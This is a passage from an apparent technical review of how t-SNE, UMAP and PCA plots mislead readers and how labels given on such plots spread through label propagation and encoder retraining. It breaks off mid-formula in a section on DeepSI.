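The proof rests on a short calculation. t-SNE computes its neighbour probabilities from squared distances. Adding the same constant $c$ to every squared distance multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+c)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+c)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

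In the earlier row of four points, the squared distances from the first point are 1, 4 and 9. Adding 100 to each gives 101, 104 and 109, so the distances become 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. The farthest point was three times as far away as the nearest and is now 4 per cent farther. The neighbour probabilities are still 0.806, 0.180 and 0.015.

One way to add a constant $c$ to every squared distance between points is to give each point an extra axis of its own and move it $\sqrt{c/2}$ along that axis. Any two points then differ on two extra axes, each of which adds $c/2$ to their squared distance.

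Bergam and colleagues use this to build an extreme case. They place half the points on one spot and the other half on a second spot one unit away, then add $c$ to every squared distance.

| Constant added | Distance within a group | Distance between groups | Silhouette in the data | Silhouette on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.05 | 0.005 | 1 |

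In all three rows, a best possible t-SNE plot shows two spots with a clean gap between them. For a real data set of measurements of 2,638 single cells, the t-SNE plot of an impostor was practically indistinguishable from that of the original. UMAP also drew much the same groups for both data sets, but in different positions. It too ignores most of the added distance, probably because it subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour before computing a weight.

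This is less of a problem for a labeller than it sounds. The impostor dataset keeps the order of the neighbours, so each point has the same nearest neighbour as before. In the construction with extra axes, the original difference between the groups remains, and a classifier could find it. An exact impostor can need nearly as many dimensions as there are points, far more than the 50 that Zhang and colleagues' robot system passes to t-SNE. Reducing the data with PCA first, as that system does, means the plots no longer match exactly. But when Bergam and colleagues tried this on 1,000 points, datasets with very different separation still gave similar plots.

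Another, more worrying theorem of theirs shows that any two plots t-SNE can produce can come from two data sets whose squared distances agree to within any margin, however small. They started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1 per cent, and got strikingly different plots depending on the change. One of their examples shows two clear groups although the distances in the data are nearly uniform. UMAP was just as unstable on the 200 points. They chose these changes deliberately, so accidental noise might not have the same effect. But distances tend to even out in spaces with many dimensions, and in many real data sets they are nearly equal.

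### Distances, sizes, gaps and lone dots

The distance between two groups is among the least reliable things to read off a t-SNE or UMAP plot, though it is the most tempting. If t-SNE weights points by a bell curve of width 1, a point 10 units away has a weight of about $10^{-22}$ and a point 20 units away about $10^{-87}$. Both are effectively zero, so the weights contain almost no information about which of two remote groups is farther away. *scBubbletree*, which introduces another way to plot single cells, checked this on 1.3 million mouse brain cells and found that cells at any given distance on the t-SNE and UMAP plots had widely varying distances in a 20-dimensional PCA space.

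A group's size and density on the plot are unsafe guides because both methods adapt to each point's surroundings. Suppose one group is an exact copy of another, but ten times as spread out and far away from it. To reach the requested perplexity, t-SNE gives the points in the wider group curves ten times as wide. The factors of ten cancel, so both groups have the same neighbour probabilities, and these don't lead t-SNE to draw the wider group any larger. A user may therefore take a tight clump for a set of nearly identical inputs when the inputs are very mixed.

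Gaps are a little more reliable, since a wide gap often separates different kinds of input. But t-SNE can create a gap where the data have none, for example by splitting an evenly spaced row of four dots into two pairs. PCA cannot do this because it only discards directions, so no two dots end up farther apart on the plot than their points are in the latent space. A gap on a PCA plot is therefore a real gap. However, PCA produces many false neighbours, because groups that differ only along the discarded directions overlap on the plot.

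Whether a dot stands alone on the plot is also weak evidence of whether the input is an outlier. Bergam and colleagues prove that with many points, t-SNE cannot separate one dot from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme that point is in the data. This is because each point's neighbour probabilities must add up to one, even if all its neighbours are remote, so there is always some pull towards other points. In practice the gap was seldom above 0.2 times that width. On a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with everything else, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside a group. Odd inputs are often the ones most worth opening, but someone who lassos a whole group gives its label to any outliers drawn inside it.

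A single added point can also hide real groups. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in 2,000 dimensions that formed two groups, which t-SNE drew correctly. They then added one point at the mean of the others. In that many dimensions, the mean is closer to almost every point than the points are to each other, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of nearly all of them and the two groups merged on the plot. A single such point affected UMAP less. With the representations of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding about 220 points halved the silhouette score of the five topics on the t-SNE plot. These points were added to distort the plot, and it is unclear how often ordinary data contain similar ones.

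### Running the method again

Because t-SNE and UMAP involve chance, an obvious test is to run them again and see which groups reappear. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with default settings on 31 data sets, 1,000 times on each one with fewer than 100,000 points and fewer times on the larger ones. They compared each plot with the first run, using a measure that ignores differences in rotation, position and scale.

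Some data sets' plots hardly changed between runs, while others changed a great deal. For an artificial set of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible groups varied. Two people using identical settings could therefore count different numbers of groups. Rerunning the method reveals this problem, and the researchers suggest drawing each dot at its median position over many runs.

They also found that a plot can be stable and wrong. They took points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, a round cloud with no groups in it. UMAP produced denser and sparser patches that do not exist in the distribution, and the patches were nearly the same in every run. The median of 1,000 runs looked almost identical to a single run. The patches come from chance variation in which points were sampled, and every run starts from the same sample. Rerunning UMAP can therefore mislead a careful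 user into concluding that the patches are real.

Catching this requires changing the data as well. Nylund and colleagues added random noise or left out some points before each run, then took the median. Noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced the spurious structure without much effect on the usual quality scores, while larger amounts made the plots worse at keeping close neighbours together. They also designed displays of the variation, such as an ellipse around each dot that covers most of the places where the dot landed. They did not test whether these displays help people.

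Earlier tools mostly did not address this problem. *t-viSNE* (2020), a system for judging how far to trust a t-SNE plot, covers most of the known pitfalls at least partly. The only topic it leaves for future work is the appearance of groups when the input is random.

### What researchers conclude from these plots

Scientists use the same plots to study cells, chemicals and companies, and their papers show how trained people interpret the plots. For *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and recorded how each one used its plot.

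| Use of the plot | Papers (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Comparing several groups | 46 |
| Giving meaning to axes or regions | 34 |
| Relating positions to another variable | 29 |
| Describing one group | 23 |
| Describing a single point | 9 |
| Comparing a few points | 8 |
| Describing outliers | 5 |

These counts include many legitimate uses. The review calls misinterpretation common, but its main text describes the kinds of misuse without counting the papers for each. Papers commonly treated distances between groups as meaningful on plots that do not preserve them. Some drew rectangles or ellipses around groups as though the boundaries were real, some divided the plot into quadrants and treated each as a group, and several ran statistical tests on the reduced data. The 46 papers that compare groups are certainly not all mistaken, because PCA was by far the most common method, and distances and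 axes on a PCA plot do have a meaning. However, Cashman and colleagues object that researchers often use PCA to look for groups when it is poorly suited to finding them.

The most common practice was to treat the plot as a test. For instance, if two kinds of honey formed separate groups, this counted as confirmation that a new sensor could tell them apart. It is riskier to conclude from overlapping groups that the classes cannot be told apart. One team could not separate three species of turmeric with PCA, but could with another method that used the species labels. A user who sees two classes mixed on a plot and blames the encoder could be wrong for the same reason.

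An expected group can be missing from the plot for three reasons: the encoder may not separate it, the projection method's neighbour links may miss it, or the layout may scatter it. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) describes a way to check the links before the layout positions any points. If the links mostly join points with different labels, no layout can recover the group. If they join the right points and the group still does not appear, the layout is the cause.

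Misreadings can also have consequences outside the laboratory. Nylund and colleagues describe a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The project published a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race, and the colours appeared to form well-defined groups. Critics objected that the figure falsely implied that race is biologically determined. The plot carried no warning that UMAP had largely created the clean separation.

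### The elephant

These plots are most disputed in single-cell biology, where each dot is a cell and the original numbers record how active its genes are. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023) that t-SNE and UMAP plots are essentially arbitrary. To make the point, they built Picasso, a neural network that forces data into any chosen outline, such as an elephant. They scored the elephant plot, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP on how well each preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. PCA did best on all three data sets, and the elephant plot did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

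Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the comparison and got the same scores. They object that both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve, rather than whether cells of one type end up together. On t-SNE and UMAP plots, a cell's neighbours were of its own type more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than 62 per cent for PCA and the elephant.

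They also counted how many of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the plot were among its ten nearest in the data. The share was between 15 and 40 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 5 per cent for the other two. So even with t-SNE and UMAP, most of a cell's neighbours on the plot were not its nearest in the data, though nearly all were of the same type. That is good enough for labelling cell types in batches, but not for finding which individual inputs the model represents most similarly.

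This is somewhat circular, because an algorithm had assigned the cell types by grouping the same data. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells whose types they knew, and they got the same result. Herring and Lister (2025) object to measures based on neighbours in *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, a conference abstract that also discusses Chari and Pachter's paper.

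Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a plot to exaggerate the separation between groups. Lause and colleagues found that cell types were much better separated on the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. They consider this an advantage, since distances over thousands of genes are so noisy that preserving them may be undesirable. Bergam and colleagues consider the same effect a failure, though they allow that it may filter out noise. Either view can be right, depending on how the members of a group differ from each other, which the plot alone does not show. Independent random noise with variance $s^2$ on each of $D$ numbers adds roughly $2Ds^2$ to every squared distance. This amount is nearly constant, and t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance. If the members of a group differ only by noise, the plot therefore shows the data with much of the noise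 removed. If they differ in ways that matter to the model, the plot hides those differences and makes the group look more uniform than it is.

Lause and colleagues agree with Chari and Pachter that nobody should trust these plots blindly or calculate anything from them, and they want every idea that comes from a plot checked in the original data. The two sides disagree about whether the plots are worth using to get ideas at all.

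### How often do people report patterns that are not there?

Even if the projection were perfect, people could still mistake chance patterns for real groups. Someone who studies a plot for ten minutes makes dozens of small comparisons and remembers the striking ones. If 22 independent comparisons each have a 5 per cent chance of looking interesting by accident, the chance that at least one does is 68 per cent. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

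Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people mistake false patterns for real ones. They asked people to explore artificial data, in which the real patterns were known, and report what they found. Over 60 per cent of the reported insights were false.

*Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics* (Garg and Wang, 2022), a set of lecture slides, describes the design in more detail. The participants were university students. One data set covered sleep and had 10 attributes, such as hours of sleep and stress level; another covered shopping and had 12. The researchers made five pairs of attributes correlate in the first and six in the second, and kept the rest unrelated. The students could chart any attribute, filter the data and write down what they noticed while thinking aloud. From recordings and eye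 tracking, the researchers also inferred which comparisons the students had made without reporting them. On average, a student reported between five and six insights and made another 22 unreported comparisons. The slides report a false discovery rate of nearly 75 per cent, and in most of the errors students saw a pattern that did not exist rather than denying a real one.

The share of false readings depends on how many real patterns there are to find. The 10 attributes formed 45 possible pairs, of which only 5 were related, so someone naming pairs at random would have been wrong about nine times in ten. The students were wrong less often than that. The share should be lower on a plot from a good encoder, where many of the groups are real.

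The researchers also tried three ways of testing the students' insights statistically. Testing them on the same data that had suggested them reduced false discoveries to 11 per cent, about twice the 5 per cent that the test should allow. Testing on fresh data gave 4.6 per cent, and a correction for the silent comparisons gave 6 per cent. A test on the original data is biased towards confirming a pattern because the student chose the pattern for looking striking in those data. Rerunning UMAP on the same points has a similar flaw.

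Better displays may help somewhat. *Odds and insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) found that some ways of showing uncertainty led people to make fewer false discoveries than they would without correction for multiple comparisons.

People also disagree about what counts as a group, even when they have only the dots to judge. In the data behind *HPSCAN* (2023), an algorithm trained to group dots as people do, agreement between raters was close to 80 per cent, and they mostly saw three groups or fewer. In a separate collection, 18 people each judged the same 60 scatterplots, and agreement was 81 per cent. So two labellers given the same plot will often draw different loops.

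When the number of groups in the data is known, people tend to see too few. In *Modeling the Influence of Visual Density on Cluster Perception in Scatterplots* (2020), people counted on average 3.27 fewer groups than the data contained (standard deviation 2.66), largely because overlapping groups look like one. This is the opposite of seeing groups in noise, but it can be just as harmful in batch labelling, because drawing one loop around two merged groups gives both the same label.

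None of these experiments measured false readings during labelling. The students in Zgraggen and colleagues' study looked at charts of attributes, and the raters judged dots with no inputs to look at. Unlike them, a labeller can open a dot and see the input, which should catch many false neighbours, such as a dog in a group of cats. Seeing the inputs is a weaker check on whether a group reflects anything real about the model, because people are good at finding something that a set of pictures has in common. Johnson and colleagues' students did so even with random samples of a model's errors.

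## How do labels given on the plot reach the rest of the data?

After a user labels something on the plot, the system may retrain the classifier $h$, redraw the plot with a different projection $\pi$, or retrain the encoder $g$.

Only retraining the encoder corrects the representation. Suppose an encoder $g$ gives a photograph of a husky, $x_1$, and one of a wolf, $x_2$, the same list of numbers. Then $h(g(x_1))=h(g(x_2))$ for any classifier $h$, so no amount of labelling will get the classifier to classify both photographs correctly while the encoder stays fixed. If the two lists differ slightly, a classifier can tell them apart, but it may need a great many labels to find the boundary. Moving the two dots apart on the plot does not change either list. Retraining the classifier is enough if the representation already separates the two animals and the classifier has not learned to use the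 difference.

Any of these changes can make the plot look cleaner. If the colours show the model's predictions, retraining the classifier tidies the colours without moving the dots. A projection method that takes labels into account places dots with the same label closer together, even if the encoder has not changed. Retraining the encoder can also do this. A user who labels a hundred images and sees mixed colours separate into neat groups therefore cannot tell from the plot whether the representation has improved. A better test is to take labelled images that were not used in training, find their nearest neighbours in the latent space, and count how often the neighbours share their class, because this count changes only if the encoder changes.

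### Labelling a group and retraining the classifier

In the simplest systems the encoder stays fixed. The user lassos some dots, deselects any that do not belong, and gives the rest one label. The system adds each labelled input's representation $g(x)$ and its label to the classifier's training set. Training adjusts the weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ in the score for each class, $w_c\cdot g(x)+b_c$, until the labelled inputs tend to score highest for their own classes. The same weights apply to every input, so the labels also affect predictions for inputs that nobody has inspected.

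Batch labelling saves the most work when nearly all the dots in the group belong to one class. Luus and colleagues added labelling to TensorBoard Projector, a version of the Embedding Projector, and counted the actions it takes. Choosing a dot and naming its class is one action, setting a slider for the number of neighbours to include is another, and deselecting each dot of a different class is one more. Suppose the user includes 40 neighbours, 3 of which belong to other classes. Five actions then produce 38 correct labels, or 7.6 per action. Adding ten more dots at the edge of the group, six of them from other classes, brings the totals to 42 correct labels and 11 actions, or 3.8 per action, so it would be better to stop earlier and start a new selection elsewhere. Skipping the three deselections in the original selection would save three actions but leave 3 of its 41 labels wrong.

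The classifier can also learn less than the number of labels suggests. Forty inputs from one tight group have nearly the same representation, so labelling them teaches the classifier about only one small region of the latent space and does little to locate the boundary with the neighbouring class.

*Human-in-the-loop* (Benato, Grosu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that shows the user how each batch of labels changes the classifier. The tool colours the background of the plot by the class that the classifier would predict at each place. For places without a dot, a second network estimates which input data would land there. The user circles some dots and labels them, and the classifier retrains within about ten seconds. The dots stay where they are, but the coloured regions behind them change. If accuracy falls, the user can undo the batch. In a demonstration, the researchers circled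 a large part of one digit's region and labelled everything in it as a 3, and accuracy fell from 87.9 to 79.3 per cent.

### Copying labels from neighbour to neighbour

Label propagation reaches unlabelled inputs more directly, by copying labels to them. Training then treats the copies, known as *pseudo-labels*, as if a person had given them. The algorithm that Benato and colleagues use in most of their work, OPFSemi, links every pair of points. The cost of a path is the length of its longest link, and the cost of getting from $s$ to $t$ is that of the cheapest path:

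$$k(s,t)=\min_{\text{paths from } s \text{ to } t}\;\;\max_{\text{links on the path}} d.$$

Each unlabelled point takes the label of the labelled point it is most closely connected to through a chain of links between points. Two points at opposite ends of a long, dense group count as closely connected, because a chain of short links joins them.

Such a chain can also carry a label into the wrong group. For example, six images might lie on a line. A, at position 0, is labelled "cat", and F, at position 6, is labelled "dog". The other four are unlabelled, including C, an unusual cat that lies between the two groups.

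| Image | True class | Position | Cost from A | Cost from F | Label copied | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | cat | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | cat | 0.62 |
| C | cat | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | cat | 0.57 |
| D | dog | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | cat (wrong) | 0.57 |
| E | dog | 4.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | cat (wrong) | 0.57 |

E gets the label "cat" even though it is 1.6 from the labelled dog, F, and 4.4 from the labelled cat, A. This happens because the path from A to E through B, C and D has no link longer than 1.2, while the link from F to E is 1.6. Without C, the gap between B and D would be 2.4, and D and E would both correctly get the label "dog".

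The last column is a measure of doubt that Benato, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Automatic Data Annotation guided by Feature Space Projection*, use to decide which copies to trust. It compares the lowest cost, $k_1$, with the lowest cost from a labelled point of any other class, $k_2$:

$$c=1-\frac{k_1}{k_1+k_2}.$$

A tie between two classes gives a confidence of 0.5, and a point much closer to one class than to any other gets a value near 1. With a threshold of 0.6, the algorithm would accept the copy for B and leave C, D and E for a person to check. But if F stood at 6.7 instead of 6, the wrong copies for D and E would have a confidence of 0.66, and the algorithm would accept them too.

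### Should labels spread on the plot or in the latent space?

Distances between points can be measured on the plot or in the latent space. The plot contains false neighbours, points that are close together there but far apart in the latent space, and any of them could let a label spread to the wrong group. This is a reason to use the latent space. But a single accidentally short distance in the latent space can cause the same error. t-SNE positions each point using many neighbours, so distances on the plot may be less affected by such accidents.

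Benato and colleagues tested both options on handwritten digits and on microscope images of human intestinal parasites. Some of the parasite sets contained faecal impurities that look much like the parasites. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, turned each digit into 128 numbers and each parasite image into 5,000. OPFSemi then copied the labels of 61 to 334 images to the rest of the training set, using distances in either the latent space or a t-SNE plot. In both cases, the researchers trained a classifier on the full representations and tested it on new images.

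They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true classes beyond what chance would produce. A perfect classifier has a kappa of 1. In the larvae set, 87 per cent of the images are impurities, so a classifier that labels every image an impurity is 87 per cent accurate but has a kappa of 0.

| Images | Correct copies, latent space | Correct copies, plot | Kappa, latent space | Kappa, plot | Kappa, no copying |
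|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 76% | 80% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Worm eggs | 95% | 98% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Protozoan cysts | 80% | 84% | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Larvae with impurities | 92% | 92% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Eggs with impurities | 50% | 73% | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Cysts with impurities | 47% | 61% | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

With a support vector machine, copying labels on the plot gave higher kappas than copying them in the latent space on every set except the larvae, where the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. On four of the six sets, though, not copying labels gave the best results, because a few hundred correct labels trained a better classifier than thousands of labels of which many were wrong. With the other classifier tested, copying on the plot did better than no copying on four sets.

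The advantage of the plot also depended on the propagation algorithm and the projection method. With another propagation algorithm, LapSVM, the latent space gave better classifiers than the plot on about half the sets. Replacing t-SNE with UMAP made the results worse overall.

In a later summary, *Pseudo Labeling and Classification of High-Dimensional Data using Visual Analytics*, Benato, Telea and Falcão conclude that a two-dimensional projection can replace the original space for this purpose. That conclusion is broader than the comparison supports. An autoencoder learns to rebuild pixels, so its latent space may separate classes poorly, and the plot might have no advantage over the latent space of a better encoder. The experiment also did not test an intermediate option, such as reducing the 5,000 numbers to 50, which would remove some noise without reducing the data to two dimensions.

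Copying labels can be unsafe even when the plot shows a clear gap between groups. *Linking Data Separation, Visual Separation, and Classifier Performance Using Pseudo-labeling* (Benato, Falcão and Telea, 2023) starts from the observation that separation on the plot mimics separation in the latent space. It often does, but Bergam and colleagues' impostor data sets show that t-SNE can draw the same wide gap when the groups are barely separated in the data. A safer check is to hide some of the known labels, copy labels to those points, and count the errors.

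### Leaving the doubtful points to a person

Copying labels worked much better when a person handled the doubtful cases. In the same 2020 study, a user set the confidence threshold with a slider. Points above it kept the labels OPFSemi had given them, and the rest appeared as black dots. The user hovered over these dots to see the images, then selected and labelled the ones that seemed clear. The resulting labels trained only the classifier, and the encoder stayed fixed.

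Kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.87 for eggs with impurities, from 0.57 to 0.81 for larvae and from 0.43 to 0.65 for cysts with impurities. On all six sets it was now higher than with no copying, and higher than when the user labelled dots without the algorithm's help. The algorithm also usually reduced the number of dots the user labelled, from 1,171 to 154 for the plain worm eggs, but it increased the number for eggs with impurities.

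Benato and colleagues tested this with only one user. They counted labelled dots rather than minutes or gestures, and a single gesture can label hundreds of dots. The comparison with fully automatic copying also involved unequal effort, since the user looked at images whose labels the algorithm had to predict.

### Labels that rearrange the plot

In TensorBoard Projector, labels also change the positions of the dots. Luus and colleagues use a semi-supervised version of t-SNE, which changes the pull between two dots once both have labels. With $N$ dots in total, the weight on the attraction between dots $i$ and $j$ is

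$$a_{ij}=\begin{cases}\dfrac1N+\dfrac{f}{N_s} & \text{same label}\\[6pt] \dfrac1N-\dfrac{f}{N_o} & \text{different labels}\\[6pt] \dfrac1N & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $N_s$ and $N_o$ are the numbers of dots with the same label as $i$ and with other labels, and $f$ sets how much the labels count. Take 2,000 dots with $f=0.01$, of which 20 share the label and 80 have other labels. The weight is normally 0.0005. For two dots with the same label it doubles to 0.001, and for two with different labels it falls to 0.000375. Dots with different labels also repel each other slightly more. The change comes in gradually so that the dots don't jump.

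This weight multiplies the neighbour probability $p_{ij}$ from ordinary t-SNE. If two images are far apart in the latent space, $p_{ij}$ is close to zero, and giving them the same label hardly pulls them together. The labels therefore mostly tighten groups the encoder already formed. They do not retrain the encoder, and the classifier trains on the original representations rather than on the dots' positions, so rearranging the plot can help only by making the next batch easier to select.

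Semi-supervised t-SNE did not reduce the labelling work on average in tests. Luus and colleagues used five sets of 1,368 to 3,000 images: blood cells, flowers, monkeys, hand signs and a general collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10. A simulated annotator selected groups of images and labelled them, and the researchers counted the actions needed to reach 80 per cent of the accuracy possible with every image labelled. The average was 65 actions with ordinary t-SNE and 67 or 68 with the semi-supervised version. Labelling random images one at a time took 118 actions, and uncertainty sampling took 145.

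The encoder made a much bigger difference. Training it further without labels, which had separated the blood-cell types on the plot, also cut the number of actions needed for blood cells from about 247 to between 58 and 83. For monkeys, the number fell from about 67 to between 18 and 28. Fewer than 100 actions were usually enough unless the encoder was poorly suited to the images.

These figures are best cases, because the simulated annotator had access to the true class of every dot. It used the classes to find the most useful group and to deselect every dot that did not belong. There were no human trials, and a person would have to search for such groups and would make some mistakes.

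### Retraining the encoder with copied labels

*Semi-supervised deep learning based on label propagation in a 2D embedded space* (Benato, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) uses copied labels to retrain the encoder as well. Its method, Deep Feature Annotation (DeepFA), starts with VGG-16, an image network already trained on everyday photographs. The network first trains on a few labelled images and computes representations for the whole training set. t-SNE plots these representations, OPFSemi copies the labels across the plot, and the network trains again on the true and copied labels together. The improved network then computes the representations for the next round. No one looks at the plot during this process, and the first images to be labelled are chosen at random.

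With labels for about 1 per cent of the images, accuracy on new images was as follows.

| Images | Labelled images | True labels only | Labels copied once | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm eggs | 17 | 81.3% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Protozoan cysts | 38 | 75.7% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Larvae with impurities | 25 | 93.1% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| Eggs with impurities | 51 | 86.2% | 92.9% | 93.6% |
| Cysts with impurities | 95 | 85.1% | 85.2% | 85.5% |
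| Digits | 50 | 66.1% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 26.6% | 22.8% | 32.4% |

The method did best where the first representation already separated the classes. In the first pass, 96 per cent of the copied labels were correct for worm eggs, but only 22 per cent were correct for CIFAR-10. Training on the copied CIFAR-10 labels made the network worse than training on the 50 true labels alone. After further rounds, the network did better than with the true labels alone, but it still misclassified about two images in three.

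The groups on the plot became tighter and better separated over the rounds, which Benato and colleagues take as a sign that the representation improved. This is weak evidence because the plot shows the images the network trained on, and training pulls together images with the same copied label even when that label is wrong. Accuracy on new images is stronger evidence, though it measures the encoder and classifier together.

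In a follow-up, *Iterative Pseudo-Labeling with Deep Feature Annotation and Confidence-Based Sampling*, Benato, Telea and Falcão (2021) keep only the copied labels whose confidence is above a threshold. This raised accuracy from 74 to 82 per cent for cysts with impurities. No single threshold was best for every dataset, and raising the threshold each round cut accuracy on digits from 80 to 65 per cent.

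This version froze the layers that compute the representation, because freezing them had worked better in a comparison without OPFSemi. In that comparison the network labelled its own training images, and its accuracy on digits fell from 63 to 44 per cent when these layers could change, but only from 61 to 59 per cent when they were frozen. Retraining these layers is the only way to correct the representation, but it also lets wrong labels damage it. Because they were frozen, the gains must have come from the classifier, and any movement of the dots between rounds must have come from t-SNE's randomness.

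*Co-Training with Active Contrastive Learning and Meta-Pseudo-Labeling on 2D Projections* (Aparco-Cardenas, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version that retrains the encoder. Two networks are trained from scratch, and each learns from the most confident labels copied on the other's plot, so that neither simply reinforces its own mistakes. A simulated annotator labels the points whose copied labels are least certain, until 5 per cent of the images have true labels. Compared with an earlier version that started with 5 per cent chosen at random, accuracy rose from 92.2 to 96.2 per cent on cysts with impurities and from 83.0 to 91.0 per cent on chest X-rays. On kidney cells it hardly changed (59.4 and 60.0 per cent). The training procedure differed in other ways too, so the choice of points may not explain the whole gain. For speed, the researchers plan to replace the t-SNE plot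 with a short list of numbers computed by the network.

The 2024 study with the coloured background was the first in the DeepFA line to test real users. DeepFA copied labels from 1 per cent of the images to the rest, and two users each had at most 15 minutes to correct the copied labels. On 3,500 digits plotted with t-SNE, accuracy rose from 75.4 to 88.7 per cent for one user and 86.0 for the other. With a PCA plot, accuracy rose by less than a percentage point for one user and fell by two points for the other. On protozoan cysts plotted with t-SNE, accuracy rose from 85.6 per cent to 86.8 for one user and 87.4 for the other. Training on all the true labels gave 87.9 per cent, so there was little room for improvement.

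However, Benato and colleagues calculated the users' scores against the current pseudo-labels, not the true classes. About 23 per cent of the digits' pseudo-labels were wrong at the start, and the users could change them as they worked. A user could therefore raise the score by making the labels easier to predict, even if they became no more accurate. The encoder also stayed fixed, as it had in the 2020 study with one user. The experiments that did retrain it used true labels from the data sets, so none of them tested whether a person working on the plot can correct the representation.

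## Can a person correct the representation itself by moving points?

Some systems let the user drag dots to where they belong, then retrain the model on the result. This looks like a more direct way to correct a representation than naming classes, but a dot has only two coordinates and the representation behind it may have hundreds. Suppose a representation has three numbers and the plot shows the first two. A user drags the dot for $(1,2,3)$ from $(1,2)$ to $(4,2)$. The new representation could be $(4,2,3)$, but $(4,2,-50)$ would put the dot in the same place. More generally, if the plot is a linear projection $y=Wz$ of the representation $z$, a change $\Delta$ in the representation produces the move $\delta$ on the plot whenever

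$$W\Delta=\delta.$$

When the plot is a linear projection of a 512-number representation, a dot's new position gives two equations in 512 unknowns, so the representation can change in 510 independent directions without moving the dot. A program could pick the smallest change that fits the new position, but the user may have meant a different one. t-SNE, UMAP and Isomap do not provide such equations, because the position of each dot depends on the other dots.

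A program that corrects the encoder also cannot adjust one input on its own, because the encoder uses the same weights for every input. A change that moves one photograph moves many others. This extends a correction to inputs the user never touched, but it can also make the representation of other inputs worse.

Designers therefore rarely try to reverse the projection. They turn the move into a looser condition, such as requiring two inputs to be closer together, and have a program search for a model that meets it. As with labels, moving points corrects the representation only if it changes the encoder.

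### Learning a new distance or a new plot

An early system used dragged points to learn how much each feature of the data should count. Brown, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Dis-Function*, measured the distance between two inputs as

$$D(x_i,x_j)=\sum_k \theta_k\,(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ and all weights start out equal. The user marks two sets of dots and drags them closer together or further apart. If a pair ends up at half its old distance on the plot, the program looks for weights that halve $D$ for that pair and leave the distances between all other pairs much as they were.

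If two wines differ by 0.1 in alcohol and by 0.9 in some meaningless feature, and each feature has a weight of 0.5, then $D=0.005+0.405=0.41$. If the user halves the distance, the target is 0.205. Ignoring alcohol would reduce $D$ by only 0.005, but cutting the weight of the meaningless feature to about 0.25 reaches the target.

Ten people tried the system on measurements of 178 wines of three kinds. Brown and colleagues had added ten columns of random numbers to the 13 real measurements, and all ten users ended up with low weights on the random columns. When the researchers classified each wine by its five nearest neighbours, accuracy was 91 per cent with equal weights and between 95 and 98 per cent with the users' weights. But the program coloured the dots by their true class, and the researchers asked users to pull dots of the same colour together, so the users did not need to know anything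 about wine. A program with access to the colours could have moved the dots instead, and the study did not compare the users with one.

Brown and colleagues also noticed that dragging points apart worked less well than dragging them together. Two points can approach each other in only one direction but can separate in any, so the whole plot sometimes rotated. To separate point A from point B, they recommend dragging A towards points that are far from B.

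In the system that Zare (2026), in *IPBC*, describes, the user's feedback changes only the plot. The user lassos dots and declares that they must, or cannot, belong together. The program adds a penalty to UMAP's loss for each such pair:

$$\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\ \text{ (must)},\qquad \max\left(0,\;m-\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\right)^2\ \text{ (cannot)}.$$

With $m=1$, a forbidden pair 0.4 apart adds 0.36 to the loss, and a pair more than 1 apart adds nothing. A clustering algorithm then finds groups on the finished plot. For handwritten digits, three rounds of feedback raised the groups' agreement with the true classes from 0.60 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program, not a person, gave the feedback by drawing five pairs of each kind per round from the true labels. Those 30 pairs involve at most 60 of the 60,000 images, so most of the gain must have come from UMAP's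 links moving other images too. Both penalties contain only positions on the plot, and the numbers that represent each image stay the same, although Zare writes that the feedback influences the latent representation directly.

### Retraining the encoder to match the user's distances

Reweighting can only stretch or shrink the features that the encoder already provides. Bian and North (2021), in *DeepSI*, retrained the encoder instead. They used BERT, a language model that turns a document into 768 numbers. After the user drags a few documents, training adjusts BERT's weights $w$ to minimise

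$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert-\lVert g_w(x_i)-g_w(x_j)\rVert\right)^2,$$

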